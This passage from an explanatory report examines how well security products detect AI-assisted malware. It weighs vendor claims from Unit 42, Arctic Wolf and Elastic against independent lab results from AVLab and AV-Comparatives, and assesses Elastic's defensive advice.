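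Software without an LLM can also alter malware so that fewer antivirus engines detect it. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) used several older automatic tools to alter malware. Most of the ten leading antivirus products it singled out resisted well, but many of the altered files got past some of the other engines on VirusTotal. VirusTotal ran 70 engines of varying strength at the time, so a fall in the number of detections may mean only that the weaker engines missed the malware, which matters little to a company that uses a strong one.

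### How Unit 42 could find no misses

Unit 42 reported that all 12 of the AI-linked files that appeared on its customers' computers set off alerts, and McBroom writes that Palo Alto's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. This doesn't contradict Arctic Wolf's 39%, because Arctic Wolf reported what signature scanners found in a file, while Palo Alto's customers also had behaviour monitoring and a sandbox.

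The 12 files are a small test, however. A product that misses one file in ten would still catch all 12 about 28% of the time. Most of the 12 were also versions of FunkSec, so a product that caught one was more likely to catch the others. If each of the five malware families counts as one test, a product that misses one in ten would get a perfect score 59% of the time.

Security software can also raise an alert without blocking the malware. McBroom says that no copy of Recipe Lister ran successfully on a protected machine, but that the software raised an alert for every version of the FunkSec ransomware "that executed on an endpoint". Some copies of FunkSec therefore seem to have started before the software reacted.

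A vendor can't count malware that its product never recorded. Palo Alto also records some files that don't set off an alert, so Unit 42's search for its 405 known samples could in principle have found one that the software had missed. But the search couldn't have found an AI-written program that nobody had recognised as malware, and the programs that evade detection best are the least likely to be recognised.

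Arctic Wolf also tested its own products by running some of its samples in a laboratory. Its main protection software blocked "the majority" before they could start, and its other products detected later activity. Arctic Wolf doesn't say how many samples it ran or how many got through, so the result can't be compared with Unit 42's.

### Independent tests of complete products

Independent laboratories regularly test complete security products, though on current malware of every kind, not just AI-written malware. AVLab's *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026) is useful because it separates malware that a product stopped before launch from malware that it stopped only once it was running. The table shows some of the results for 395 cases, with percentages converted to counts.

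| Product | Stopped before launch | Stopped while running | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESET Smart Security | 395 | 0 | 0 |
| Elastic Defend | 366 | 29 | 0 |
| Emsisoft Enterprise Security | 351 | 44 | 0 |
| F-Secure Total | 232 | 163 | 0 |
| Trend Micro Internet Security | 392 | 0 | 3 |

In AVLab's test, F-Secure's product let 41% of the malware start but still stopped all of it. A product that at first fails to recognise 39% of AI-written files could likewise block all of them later. The comparison isn't exact, because the first stage of AVLab's test includes blocking dangerous websites and checking downloads as well as matching signatures.

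In March 2026, the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives tested 16 business products on 1,000 recent malware samples. Its *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) reports that the products stopped between 96% and 100% of the samples, and that only Elastic's stopped them all. AAP's *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* reported that in a separate test of 400 online attacks between March and June, the products from Elastic, Kaspersky and Bitdefender shared the best result, 99.8%.

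AV-Comparatives doesn't say how many of the 1,000 samples AI had helped to write, but the scores limit how many of those the products could have missed. If AI had helped to write 100 of the samples and a product had missed 50 of those, it would have scored at most 95%, and every product scored higher. So either AI-written malware was a small part of the test, or the products stopped most of it.

The main weakness of these tests is that a laboratory can use only files it already knows to be malicious. Companies also chose their own products' settings in AV-Comparatives' test, and Elastic set its malware detection to "aggressive". With that setting, the product raised no false alarms on common business software, but AV-Comparatives rated its false alarms on other software "High", meaning it wrongly flagged between 31 and 65 harmless programs or files. Elastic (2026) acknowledges this in a post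 promoting the result, and says its aggressive prevention is "exactly why our protection numbers are so high". A customer with less aggressive settings might get fewer false alarms and less protection.

### Elastic's advice to defenders

In the 2025 press release, Elastic recommends AI-assisted detection and behaviour analysis, with people making the key decisions. It also recommends stronger browser defences and stricter identity checks. In the executive summary, Elastic advises relying less on signatures, then adds a line promoting Elastic Security.

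Behaviour analysis is useful whether or not AI wrote the malware. It stopped DynoWiper in Poland, which shows no sign of having been written by AI. The case for relying less on signatures is weaker. Elastic's product stopped 93% of the malware in AVLab's test before it could start. AVLab attributes a slight improvement at this stage across all products largely to new versions of known malware families, which signatures can often recognise. Arctic Wolf, which also sells behaviour monitoring, still calls signatures an essential first layer.

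AI-driven detection, which Elastic sells, has a mixed record. It can recognise malware that has no signature, but Saha and Shukla's classifiers did worse on AI-written programs. *LLMalMorph* reports that up to 91% of the altered versions of some programs fooled one machine-learning detector. How well these systems work depends on their training data and the product's other checks. Elastic advises keeping people involved, and its false alarms support that advice, because automatically blocking a harmless program can stop somebody's work.

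The advice on browsers is based on Kerr's count of malware that steals browser data, regardless of who wrote the code. Companies can respond without a new security product, by limiting which browser extensions employees may install. Elastic's suggestion to "expand visibility into credential theft attempts" is closer to its business, because its software collects and searches records of such attempts.

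Elastic gave much of its identity advice before it linked AI to the rise in generic malware. In its leaflet for security teams, Elastic (2024) told companies to require multi-factor authentication and replace exposed passwords. Multi-factor authentication might have prevented the break-in at Change Healthcare. It may not stop someone with a stolen login cookie, so companies also need to end open sessions after a theft.

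The 2025 press release adds "know-your-customer" practices, which are checks on customers' identities. These can help a bank spot a false identity, but they won't stop a loader on an employee's laptop.
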